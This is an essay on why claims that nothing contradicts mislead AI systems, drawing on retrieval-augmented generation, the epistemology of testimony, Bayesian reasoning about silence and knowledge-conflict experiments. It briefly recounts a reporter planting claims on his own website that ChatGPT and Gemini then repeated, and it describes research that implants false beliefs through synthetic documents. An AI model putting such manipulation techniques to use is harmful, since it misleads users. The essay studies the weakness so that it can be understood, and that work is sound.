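# Why uncontested claims are the weak point of AI belief formation

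## What an uncontested claim is and how an AI system comes to accept one

An uncontested claim is one that nothing in a given body of evidence contradicts. Such claims matter for language models and the search assistants built on them because these systems get most of their information about the world by reading. A reader who cannot observe the world directly often catches a false statement only because another text disagrees with it.

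In an invented example, a page on a local-history website says that Edvin Tarrow, an organ builder who died in 1911, learned his trade in Leipzig. He learned it in Utrecht, but the workshop register that proves this is in a city archive, and nobody has scanned it. No other page on the web mentions his training, so when a student asks an AI assistant where Tarrow trained, it answers "Leipzig" and links to the page. That error was an honest mistake, but people can also exploit the lack of other sources. Gizmodo recounted how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to repeat claims about his hot-dog eating by publishing them on his own website.

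### Two routes from text to belief

The assistant could learn the claim about Leipzig during training. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and the model picks up facts as it does so. Its memory is what it learned in training and can state without being given a text to consult. Papers call this parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

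Language models, at least small ones, seldom learn a fact from a single page. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 made-up people into ordinary web text and trained small models on the result. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. There is no fixed minimum number of exposures, though. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a somewhat larger model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times between two checks of its progress.

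So the assistant more probably got "Leipzig" from its context, which is the text available to the model when it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far and any pages from a search. A claim there needs to appear only once, because the model can read it while answering.

The usual way to bring pages in is retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering by first fetching documents and then writing from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described a system with three steps. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia, and picks the five or ten closest. The system then joins the retrieved text to the question. Finally a language model, the generator, writes an answer from the two together. In the simpler of their two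 versions, the generator works from each passage separately and the system adds up the results:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor measures a passage's relevance by how close it is to the question. The second is the probability the generator assigns to an answer, given that passage. Neither measures whether the passage is true. Agreement between passages does matter, because an answer that several passages support collects weight from each of them. But when only one passage deals with the topic, as with Tarrow, that passage can take nearly all the weight, and its answer wins because no other passage offers a competing one.

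A system that retrieves documents can still draw on what its model learned in training. In one question set, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, using either indirect clues in the passages or information from the generator's training.

Newer assistants keep the three steps but let the model control them. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, the model decides whether to search, the system runs the search and returns the results, and the model writes an answer with citations. Claude searches when a question concerns something recent, changeable or outside its training data, and answers questions about established facts from memory. It can search repeatedly, and a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches.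 In recent versions of the tool, the model also writes code that filters the results before they enter the context. The model therefore reads only a small selection of the web and may never see a page that contradicts a claim.

### What it means for a model to believe something

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs, arguing that they continue a text without making any judgement about the world. We can leave that dispute open by defining belief through behaviour, which assumes nothing about inner experience. A model believes a claim if it tends to assert it, reason from it and maintain it when questioned.

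Researchers can measure a disposition of this kind. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on synthetic documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350. They then gave it tasks that involved the temperature only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and had a second model argue against the false figure over four turns of debate. They also checked whether the network's internal representation of the implanted claim resembled those of true statements it had already learned. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to each model about every case in a set, for example whether a given patient should have a test for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers.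 For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable, so the word "belief" fits them less well.

The definition covers both routes, but a belief from context is more fragile because it lasts only as long as the context does. The next student to ask about Tarrow gets "Leipzig" only if the search finds the page again. Slocum and colleagues also found that the model often dropped claims placed only in its instructions when challenged. However, most of those claims contradicted the model's memory, whereas its memory is unlikely to contain anything about Tarrow's training.

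Belief comes in degrees, and calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that turn out to be true. A calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. An assistant that replied "one local-history page gives Leipzig, and nothing else turned up" would have come close to abstaining.

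### Four bodies of evidence

Whether anything contradicts a claim depends on where one looks, so "uncontested" means little until one names the body of evidence. Four bodies matter for AI systems:

- The world's writing: everything that anyone has written down, including paper archives and pages behind paywalls.
- The training data: the text that the developers collected, up to some date.
- The retrieved pages: what the search brought into the context for this question.
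- The model's memory: whatever of the training data the model retained.

A contradiction can be present in one of these and missing from another. The workshop register contradicts the claim about Tarrow, so the claim is contested in the world's writing but uncontested in the other three. If the archive had burned down, the claim would be uncontested in all four, but it would still be false.

A claim can also go uncontested because it concerns events after a model's training data ends. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Newspapers reported that Indonesia had joined, but the model's training data ended earlier and contained nothing to contradict the claim, so only a search could have exposed it.

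The loss of a contradiction is harder to see when it happens between training data and memory. Suppose fifty pages repeat a bogus quotation and one page corrects it. The training data contain the contradiction, but if the thresholds that Lu and Zhang found apply here, the model may have learned the quotation and not the correction.

A model's memory can also contradict a claim that no retrieved page contradicts. If a search returns a single page stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, nothing in the context disagrees, but any competent model has learned that it weakens with the square. A claim can also be contested in the context but not in memory. For example, two news sites may give different casualty figures for this morning's ferry accident, which a model that finished training last year knows nothing about.

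Researchers call these clashes knowledge conflicts. *MillStone* (2025) credits a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues with the usual division into conflicts between context and memory, between pieces of context, and between parts of memory. The situation where none of these conflicts arises has no standard name.

A claim can be contested even if nobody has set out to deny it. If one page dates Tarrow's apprenticeship to 1835 and another dates his birth to 1840, the second contradicts the first, but a reader has to compare the dates to see this. A model can therefore fail to detect that a claim is contested even when the text it is given contains the contradiction.

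How strongly a lack of contradiction supports a claim depends on coverage, which is how likely it is that a false claim on the topic would have been contradicted somewhere the system can see. A topic with very low coverage may be a data void. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses this term for search topics on which little or no reliable material exists. Tarrow's training is one such topic.

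### What "uncontested" does not mean

Corroboration is support for a claim from a second, independent source, meaning one that gathered its information separately from the first. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) applies this definition to news, counting both reprints and rewrites of an agency story as copies. If ten genealogy sites copied the page on Tarrow, the claim would look well supported but still rest on one person's mistake.

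An uncontested claim is different from a generally agreed one. Nearly everyone accepts that the Earth is round, but a few websites deny it, so the claim is generally agreed but contested on the web. The claim that Tarrow trained in Leipzig is uncontested, but it isn't generally agreed, because hardly anyone has considered it.

The fact that a claim is uncontested also doesn't show that anyone has checked it. Checking a false claim often produces the first text that contradicts it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the rumour that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers took it up, no document stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers traced the rumour to the false premise that the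 vaccines used an oil harvested from sharks, and then published a report. Glockner and colleagues examined 75 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and found that the fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that contradicted the claim directly. For 49, they had to trace where the claim came from and attack its basis. A fact-checker can also ask the people concerned. When Russian media invented a Danish pilot killed in Ukraine, the Danish military denied the story in an email to the monitoring company NewsGuard, quoted in *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025).

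New claims are often uncontested because nobody has had time to challenge them, but an error about an organ builder can go unchallenged for a century. Uncontested claims also differ from uncheckable ones. No evidence could now settle what Tarrow dreamed the night before he died, but an afternoon in the archive would settle where he trained.

Whether a claim is contested is separate from whether it is corroborated, so four combinations are possible. The examples treat web pages as the body of evidence.

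| | Corroborated | Not corroborated |
|---|---|---|
| Contested | Two reporters separately count about 400 marchers; the police put the number at 150. | An anonymous post announces that a mayor has resigned; the town's own site shows her chairing a meeting the next day. |
| Uncontested | Two surveyors separately measure a church tower at 41 metres; nobody gives another figure. | One page has Tarrow training in Leipzig; no other page mentions his training. |

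Professional fact-checking has a rough equivalent for each cell. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had annotators label each as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The match is inexact because a single good source can earn "supported", and the label for conflicting evidence also covers true claims that mislead by omission. In the largest part of the collection, 56.8% of claims were refuted and only 9.2% had too little evidence. Those shares are a poor guide to claims in general, because journalists tend to pick claims they suspect are false or misleading. Still, a careful annotator would file Tarrow's training under "not enough evidence", whereas the assistant answered "Leipzig".

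### The thesis as an argument

The idea that uncontested claims are the weak point of AI belief formation rests on an argument in five steps:

1. AI systems judge most claims by other text.
2. Disagreement in that text is the main signal that lowers their confidence in a claim.
3. An uncontested claim gives no such signal.
4. Where coverage is thin, the signal is missing whether the claim is true or false.
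5. So AI systems accept false uncontested claims about as readily as true ones.

Step 1 partly describes how the systems work. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the strong claim that language models have no access to ground truth, because they depend on samples that humans control and cannot weigh evidence as a form of ground truth. But a model that runs code can test a claim about a program, or redo a sum, without consulting a second page. How accurate "most" is in step 1 is an empirical question.

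Step 2 is the empirical premise that other grounds for doubt matter less in practice than disagreement, so it takes experiments to establish. Drawing on work about how people evaluate testimony, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) distinguishes between asking who is speaking and asking whether the content is internally consistent. The premise is compatible with either question making a model doubt a lone page.

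Step 3 is true by definition if the claim is uncontested in every body of evidence the system draws on. But if the system's memory contradicts a lone page, the signal exists.

Step 4 mixes definition with fact. By definition, a topic has thin coverage if a false claim about it would probably go uncontradicted. It is a matter of fact, determined by who writes what, which topics have thin coverage and how much of what people ask about falls within them. Step 5 is also limited to these topics.

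Step 5 also requires that the system's other signals fail to separate true claims from false ones, which the first four steps do not establish. Plausibility or a site's reputation might help separate them. It is therefore worth testing the conclusion directly, as well as through its premises, by giving a system true and false uncontested claims and counting how many of each it accepts. Metales and colleagues made a comparison of this sort with reports about invented people and found nearly equal rates of acceptance.

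Uncontested claims are a weak point only if an AI system accepts true and false ones at the same rate and that rate is high. A system that abstained on every claim with a single source would treat true and false claims alike, but it would mislead nobody. Whether a system meets both conditions is a matter for experiment.

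## When the absence of contradiction is evidence

Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely conclude that it is still standing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg summarized this reasoning in the title of *If That Were True I Would Have Heard About It By Now* (2011). The reasoning has two premises: that news would have arrived if the event had happened, and that no news has arrived.

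People often believe an uncontested claim because they assume, usually without noticing, that someone would have contradicted it by now if it were wrong. For example, a reader might accept that a bridge dates to 1931 after finding that date on one page and no other date anywhere. The assumption is probably true for a famous bridge but probably not for a footbridge outside a village, so the lack of a competing date for the footbridge is very weak evidence that 1931 is right.

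Intelligent people can misjudge when not having heard something is evidence against it. In an essay for the Illinois Times, Goldberg described telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it. But the fall had received little news coverage, so he had no reason to doubt it just because he hadn't heard.

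### What has to hold before silence counts

In *Relying on Others* (2010), Goldberg listed five conditions that together make a belief of this kind reliable enough to count as knowledge, provided it is also true. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), Pedersen and Kallestrup kept the list but replaced Goldberg's source that investigates and reports with one that tracks the facts and makes evidence available, so that the conditions also fit eyesight and other sources that are not people. This looser wording suits search indexes and training data too.

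The first condition is that some source keeps track of matters of this kind. Newspapers do this for the Eiffel Tower, but nobody does it for Edvin Tarrow, the organ builder whose page wrongly says he trained in Leipzig. The archive that holds the workshop register has no reason to check local-history websites against it. Goldberg points out that many readers still assume a level of local reporting that disappeared when local news outlets closed. For an AI system, the source must also publish where the system can read it, which rules out an archivist who only answers letters.

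The source's coverage must also be reliable, meaning that the source usually finds out the truth and makes it available. The friend who doubted the fall in poverty had competent news sources that happened to publish little on the subject. Goldberg mentions a devoted Fox News viewer who dismisses sound reports on climate change because Fox did not carry them. Training data also omit whatever the developers could not obtain or chose to filter out, and a model has no list of the omissions.

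A false claim can be contradicted in two ways. Someone may state the truth for their own reasons, as when a railway timetable contradicts a blog post that gives the wrong departure time. Otherwise, someone has to notice the error and think it worth correcting. Many sources state common facts for their own reasons, but errors about obscure facts often stand unless someone deliberately corrects them.

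The third condition is that enough time has passed for someone to discover an error and report it. For a model answering from memory, that time ends when its training data end. A claim published ten years before that date had ten years to attract a contradiction, while one published in the final month had at most a month. If nobody contradicted either, both look equally uncontested in the training data, but the lack of contradiction may be much stronger evidence for the older claim. A search can find later corrections, but only after somebody has written them and the search engine has indexed them.

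Fourth, the source must in fact have been silent. A person with one newspaper can check this easily. A search assistant observes only that the few pages it opened contain no contradiction, and it needs a further reason to conclude that no other page contains one. A model working from memory cannot look through its training text, so it can establish at most that it recalls no contradiction when it produces the answer.

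The last condition is receptivity, which means that if the source had reported, the report would have reached the believer. Suppose the archive did scan the workshop register. The scan would be a list of names and dates under Dutch headings, and a retriever that ranks text by its closeness to the question "Where did Edvin Tarrow train?" might well place it below a dozen pages about organs. Axel Gelfert, whose work Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss, holds that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picked it up, as when national papers carry an agency's report. This requirement may be stricter for a model than for a person, because a person can learn a correction from reading it once, while Lu and Zhang's results suggest that a small model may not retain one that appears only a few times in its training data.

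All of these conditions must hold for a reader to see a false claim contradicted, so the overall chance can be low even when each condition is likely. Suppose somebody must look into the claim, find and publish the truth, do so in time, and get the result to the reader, and each step has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the reader sees a contradiction is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so about a third of false claims would appear uncontested.

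When all the conditions hold, absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Pedersen and Kallestrup derive this from their principle of good coverage, which says that for a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. If the person has no evidence for a claim, the principle implies that the claim is false and its negation is true. Since the negation is true, the principle also implies that the person has evidence for it. The derivation works only for claims within the well-covered proportion, and it does not show how strong the evidence is, which requires probabilities.

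### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

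Here the evidence is silence. Let d be the chance that a false claim would have met a contradiction the reader can see, and f the chance that a true claim would have. The first of these is coverage, as defined earlier. A true claim then meets silence with probability 1 − f and a false one with probability 1 − d, so:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The reason for including f is that people contradict true claims too. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was alive. While the obituary was up, a respected news magazine contradicted the true claim that he was living.

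On a topic that many people follow closely, the chance d that a false claim is contradicted might be 0.95, and the chance f that a true claim is contradicted might be 0.05. Silence then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A claim that began at even odds now has a 95% chance of being true. On a thinly covered topic, d might be 0.05 and f 0.01. The factor is then 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and the same claim moves from 50% to 51%.

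Suppose the well-covered topic and the thinly covered topic each have 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims. On the well-covered topic, contradictions turn up for 950 of the false claims and 50 of the true ones, which leaves 950 true and 50 false claims uncontested. On the thinly covered topic, contradictions turn up for only 50 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones, which leaves 990 true and 950 false claims uncontested.

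Suppose a reader learns from well-covered topics how much to trust a lack of contradiction, then applies the factor of 19 to the thinly covered one. The reader will be 95% confident in claims that are true 51% of the time, and so will expect about 5 errors in every 100 such claims when there are 49. The reader can't detect this mistake from the claims themselves, because an uncontested claim looks the same in both settings.

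The size of the mistake also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

| Chance of truth before considering the silence | After silence on the well-covered topic (factor 19) | After silence on the thin topic (factor 1.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

For the cases in the right-hand column, the absence of contradiction provides almost no evidence that a claim is true. Any justified confidence has to come from the claim's plausibility or from what the reader knows about its source.

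The likelihood ratio for an actual contradiction is f/d, which is 1/19 on the well-covered topic and 1/5 on the thin one. A contradiction on the thin topic would therefore lower confidence in a claim from 50% to about 17%. So a system can be right to lower its confidence sharply when sources disagree, on either kind of topic, and still be wrong to raise it when they don't.

Even when most false claims are disputed, silence is informative only if true claims are disputed at a different rate. On a forum whose members dispute 90% of all claims, true or false, silence is no evidence either way. If a company's lawyers deny every damaging report that is true and ignore the absurd ones, true reports can be disputed more often than false ones, and then silence counts against a report.

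When critics of the Iraq war pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction, Donald Rumsfeld answered that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think that he was not entitled to the slogan here. The disagreement is about how likely searches would have been to turn up evidence if there had been weapons to find.

In practice, d is hard to estimate. Recalling false claims in a field and counting how many were contradicted gives too high an estimate, because people mostly learn that a claim was false from the contradiction itself. The overestimate is probably worst where coverage is thinnest. Training data have the same bias, since any falsehood that the text identifies as false has been contradicted. An unbiased estimate would need errors found another way, for example by checking every claim in a random sample from local-history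 pages against the archives.

### Whether a hearer needs reasons to believe

If a lack of contradiction adds so little evidence on a topic few people discuss, whether to believe a claim depends on how likely it was to be true before taking that lack into account. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer may assume at that earlier stage. They call the subject testimony, meaning anything one person tells another in speech or writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the main positions by whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable.

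On the more permissive view, a hearer needs no such reasons. She may believe what a speaker says unless she has a defeater, meaning information that suggests the testimony is false or unlikely to be true and that nothing else has cancelled. Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, quotes Thomas Reid's classic statement of this view from 1764. Reid compared human judgement to a pair of scales that tips towards belief by itself when nothing lies in the opposite pan. This is close to how people treat uncontested claims, and Reid thought they were right to do so.

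Reid's case rests partly on an analogy with the senses. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought nature or God had likewise disposed them to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when not to. Tyler Burge's more recent version appeals to reason instead. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), Burge holds that a hearer is entitled by default to rely on her source's rationality. This entitlement does not depend on experience, but experience can overturn it. Coady, another defender of the default right, stressed that nobody has the time or resources to confirm more than a fraction of the history, medicine and biology they accept, and that checking one person's word against another's soon becomes circular.

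Hume took the opposite view in *Of Miracles* (1748), arguing that we trust testimony only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts, so our trust should vary with our experience of each kind of report. He listed several grounds for suspicion: witnesses contradict one another, are few in number or of doubtful character, stand to gain from what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Only the first involves a contradiction, and a reader can look for the others in a single uncontested report.

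Fricker (1994) argues Hume's side in more detail in *Against Gullibility*, calling the default right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone competent in a language knows that speakers lie and make honest mistakes, and that on some subjects they do so often. If a significant share of assertions are false, the mere fact that someone asserted something cannot justify believing it. A hearer has to assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent on the subject.

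Fricker allows a hearer to assume by default that a speaker is sincere, as long as the hearer stays alert for signs of deceit. The hearer may also assume that the speaker is competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast and the familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

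The two views differ on whether the student who asked about Tarrow may believe the page. If there is a default right to trust, the student may, since nothing available counts against the page. On Fricker's view, the student would first have to learn something about who wrote the page and how that person came to know, because the training of a long-dead organ builder is well outside the range of subjects on which people are nearly always right.

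Fricker's position has a practical weakness. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) draws on psychological research about how well people detect lies and concludes that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites other researchers who interpret the evidence differently. Monitoring is probably even harder with written text, because Fricker relied on tone of voice and manner to reveal insincerity, and a web page has neither. A sincere author who has misread a record also shows no sign of deceit.

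Faulkner doubted that hearers often have only an assertion to go on, as the dispute assumes. They have a lifetime's experience of which kinds of testimony prove reliable. A patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without conscious inference, but would drop the belief on learning that the doctor's qualifications were fake, which shows that the patient's trust rested partly on believing the qualifications were real. Even someone who asks for directions in an occupied country and has no general trust in strangers can notice that a passer-by is friendly, unhurried and willing to repeat the directions. Under Bayes' rule, beliefs and observations like these determine the odds that a claim is true before the hearer considers that nobody has contradicted it.

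### Why "believe unless defeated" needs defeaters

Both sides agree that a hearer should give up a belief when she meets an undefeated defeater. But for those who accept a default right, defeaters are the only safeguard, so the quality of the resulting beliefs depends on how often false claims come with defeaters.

Suppose that contradictions are the only defeaters. A believer who follows the rule then accepts a share 1 − d of the false claims she meets and 1 − f of the true ones. On the well-covered topic above, she accepts 5% of false claims and 95% of true ones. On the thin topic, she follows the rule just as carefully but accepts 95% of false claims and 99% of true ones, so the rule barely separates them.

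According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some defenders of the default right, such as Goldberg and Henderson, also require the hearer to be on the lookout for defeaters, or at least sensitive to them. Fricker had argued earlier that a constant duty to look out for signs of untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker, so it gives up most of the default right. Vigilance also helps only if there is a contradiction within reach. d is the chance that such a contradiction exists multiplied by the chance that the hearer notices it if it does. If the first chance is 0.05, even perfect vigilance raises d only to 0.05.

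Dishonest people have long understood this. Hume retold Lucian's account of the false prophet Alexander, who began his career in Paphlagonia, a remote region where few people could expose him. People elsewhere who heard the stories had no way to get better information. Educated people could have refuted him, but they were content to laugh at the tales and did not learn the facts they needed to do so. Alexander chose a place where d was low, and the contempt of the educated helped keep it low.

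Even when nothing contradicts a claim, a hearer can have other defeaters for it. Fricker distinguished evidence that a proposition is false from circumstances that only cancel the right to presume it true. An anonymous product review on the manufacturer's own website illustrates the second kind. The review may be accurate and uncontradicted, but the reader can see that the reviewer had a motive to praise the product. A believer who responds to such circumstances depends less on coverage. How far language models respond to them is an empirical question, and the default right does not ensure that they do.

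### What general distrust would cost

Many true beliefs rest on a single source that nothing contradicts, so withholding belief from all such claims would exclude them. A person usually knows what a colleague did at the weekend, or what a grandparent's first job was, because one person mentioned it and nobody disagreed. Reid thought that if people had to find reasons before believing, most could not find them for "the thousandth part of what is told them". Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers on both sides of the dispute regard testimony as an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only one that could give us as broad a range of knowledge as we usually think we have.

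Faulkner set out the objection in five steps. We mostly lack reasons for accepting testimony. When we do have reasons, they are usually too weak to justify the belief. So if accepting testimony without reasons were unjustified, few of our beliefs from testimony would be justified. But many are. Therefore accepting testimony without reasons must be justified, other things being equal.

Faulkner rejected the first two steps, arguing that background knowledge of speakers, topics and situations usually does supply reasons, and that these can be good evidence. If he is correct, the argument fails to establish a default right. It still counts against general distrust, because the beliefs it appeals to remain justified, only for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a traveller asks a stranger the way to a hotel. The traveller seems justified in following the directions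 on any view that most people would accept.

The objection is also stronger when most claims are true to begin with. Of 1,000 uncontested claims on the thin topic, drawn from a population in which 90% of claims are true, about 904 are true and 96 are false. Rejecting them all avoids 96 errors but gives up 904 truths, which is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than about nine times as much harm as a true one does good. Believing the wrong city for Tarrow's apprenticeship would harm hardly anyone, but believing the wrong dose for a rare medicine could easily pass that threshold. An assistant could also state the claim and add that it has a single source, which keeps most of the truths without presenting the errors as settled.

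I think this is a sound objection to distrusting every claim that lacks a second source, but it doesn't support treating silence as a good reason for belief on thinly covered topics. In the example, the claims were 90% likely to be true before anyone considered the silence, which added less than half a percentage point. They are worth believing because people in that population mostly get such things right.

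That starting figure depends on how the claims were written. It may be reasonable for local historians writing about organ builders, who are sometimes careless but seldom have a reason to deceive. It is much less reasonable when authors choose a topic because nobody will contradict them, as Alexander chose Paphlagonia. If only 30% of the claims in such a group are true, the lack of contradiction on a thin topic raises the figure to 31%. A reader who believes them all then accepts more than two false claims for every true one.

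## What models do when the evidence conflicts

The argument that uncontested claims are a weak point depends on the assumption that disagreement is the main thing that lowers an AI system's confidence. If so, a model should be much less likely to accept a false claim once something contradicts it. Researchers have studied disagreement closely, usually by creating it and recording which claim the model accepts.

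### Three kinds of conflict and the standard experiment

Researchers distinguish three kinds of knowledge conflict: context-memory, inter-context (between two texts in front of the model) and intra-memory. Nobody can read an intra-memory conflict directly from a network's parameters, so *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as a change in the model's answer when a question is reworded.

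Studying intra-memory conflict would show whether disagreement in the training data makes a model less sure of a fact, but few researchers have done so. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists only two notable studies. In one, Marjanovic and colleagues found that models were more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones, which fits the assumption that disagreement makes models less sure. The finding doesn't cover facts that hardly anyone has written about, which are neither disputed nor settled.

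Most experiments concern context-memory conflict and follow the same steps. The experimenter asks a question without supplying any text and treats the answer as the model's memory. The experimenter then shows the model a text that supports a different answer, repeats the question, and counts how often the model switches. The usual summary is the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = answers kept / (answers kept + answers switched)

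A model that never switches scores 100%, and one that always switches scores 0%. Answers that match neither side drop out of the calculation.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of this in small question-answering models. The researchers gave a model passages containing the right answers, kept only the questions it answered correctly, and replaced the answer in each passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". Larger models kept the original answer more often. On questions resembling their training data, the rate at which they did so rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

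The models mainly kept answers they had learned in training. For one model the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in its training data, and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Longpre and colleagues also compared the model's confidence before and after the swap. The model was more confident with the original passage 74% of the time on questions from its training set, and 64% of the time on questions with unfamiliar answers, where 50% would mean no difference. Contradiction therefore tended to lower confidence, and did so more often when the model had already learned the answer. Clumsy wording may explain part of the effect, because the researchers judged the new name a grammatical fit in only 84% of the altered passages they graded.

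Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names made the false text too easy to reject. A passage that calls London the American capital but still mentions the Washington Monument is plainly odd. They had ChatGPT write a whole coherent passage in support of each contrary answer and showed these to eight models. They also varied how many passages agreed with the model's memory. For questions about people, films and places, ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept the remembered answer this often:

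| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against the model's memory | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% |

The models rarely kept their remembered answer when every passage contradicted it. A single supporting passage, even against two opposing ones, raised the share of remembered answers that GPT-4 kept from about 9% to 50%. So these models accepted a claim that only their memory contradicted almost as readily as one that nothing contradicted, and were much less likely to accept it when another text contradicted it too. Memory mattered more for well-known subjects. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. *MillStone* summarizes a later and much larger test, which also found that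 models readily accept outside evidence and favour evidence that matches their memory.

### Real documents in place of invented ones

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing contested claims with uncontested ones. The researchers collected 920 pairs of real web documents, each pair giving opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They used scientific evidence to decide which answer was right. Each model answered from memory, with only the wrong document, with only the right document, and with both.

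GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.2% of questions correctly from memory but only 42.3% when it saw only the wrong document. Adding the right document brought its accuracy back to between 78.8% and 83.3%, depending on which document came first. GPT-4o fell less, from 77.5% to 64.5%, and rose to between 81.1% and 94.5% with both documents. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 77.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to between 54.4% and 59.6%.

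These figures suggest that a false document misleads models most when it is the only one they see, but two features of the design inflate the contrast. The prompt told the models to answer from the documents, so some of the errors may reflect obedience more than belief. The second document also supplied the right answer while contradicting the wrong one, so a model could answer correctly by copying it without becoming less sure of the first. To isolate the effect of disagreement, an experimenter would need a second document that disputes the claim without offering an alternative.

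### A formula for how answers shift

Counting switches shows only which answer comes out on top. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability that a model gives to each possible answer before and after it reads a message proposing one of them. In their example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They propose that the odds change according to this law:

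p(v) / p(y) = [q(v) / q(y)]^w × e^φ

The symbols mean the following:

- v is the answer that the message proposes, here 137.
- y is any other answer, such as 127.
- q is the probability the model gave an answer before the message, so q(v)/q(y) is the prior odds.
- p is the probability the model gives after the message, so p(v)/p(y) is the final odds.
- w is the prior weight, which sets how much of the model's earlier opinion survives. Kawada and Kellis write it as 1 + a.
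- φ is the push that the message gives to the proposed answer, and e is the constant 2.718. A push of 0 leaves the odds alone, a push of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and a push of 7 multiplies them by about 1,100.

A rational reader follows Bayes' rule, which is the special case where w is 1 and e^φ is the likelihood ratio. A weight w below 1 moves the prior odds closer to even odds before the new evidence is applied.

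Suppose a model starts out thinking 137 is a thousand times less likely than 127. If it gives that prior a weight of 0.4, the odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 16. A report that adds 7 to the natural log of the odds then makes 137 the favourite by 69 to 1. A rational reader would add the same 7 to the full prior and end up at roughly even odds.

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in eight domains that included arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. The prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models they tested most fully on arithmetic, and between 0.13 and 0.69 in 51 other combinations of model and domain. It never reached the rational value of 1. The push on the proposed answer was between 7 and 36. The formula is approximate for the full range of answers, because part of the push also reached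 answers the message had not proposed.

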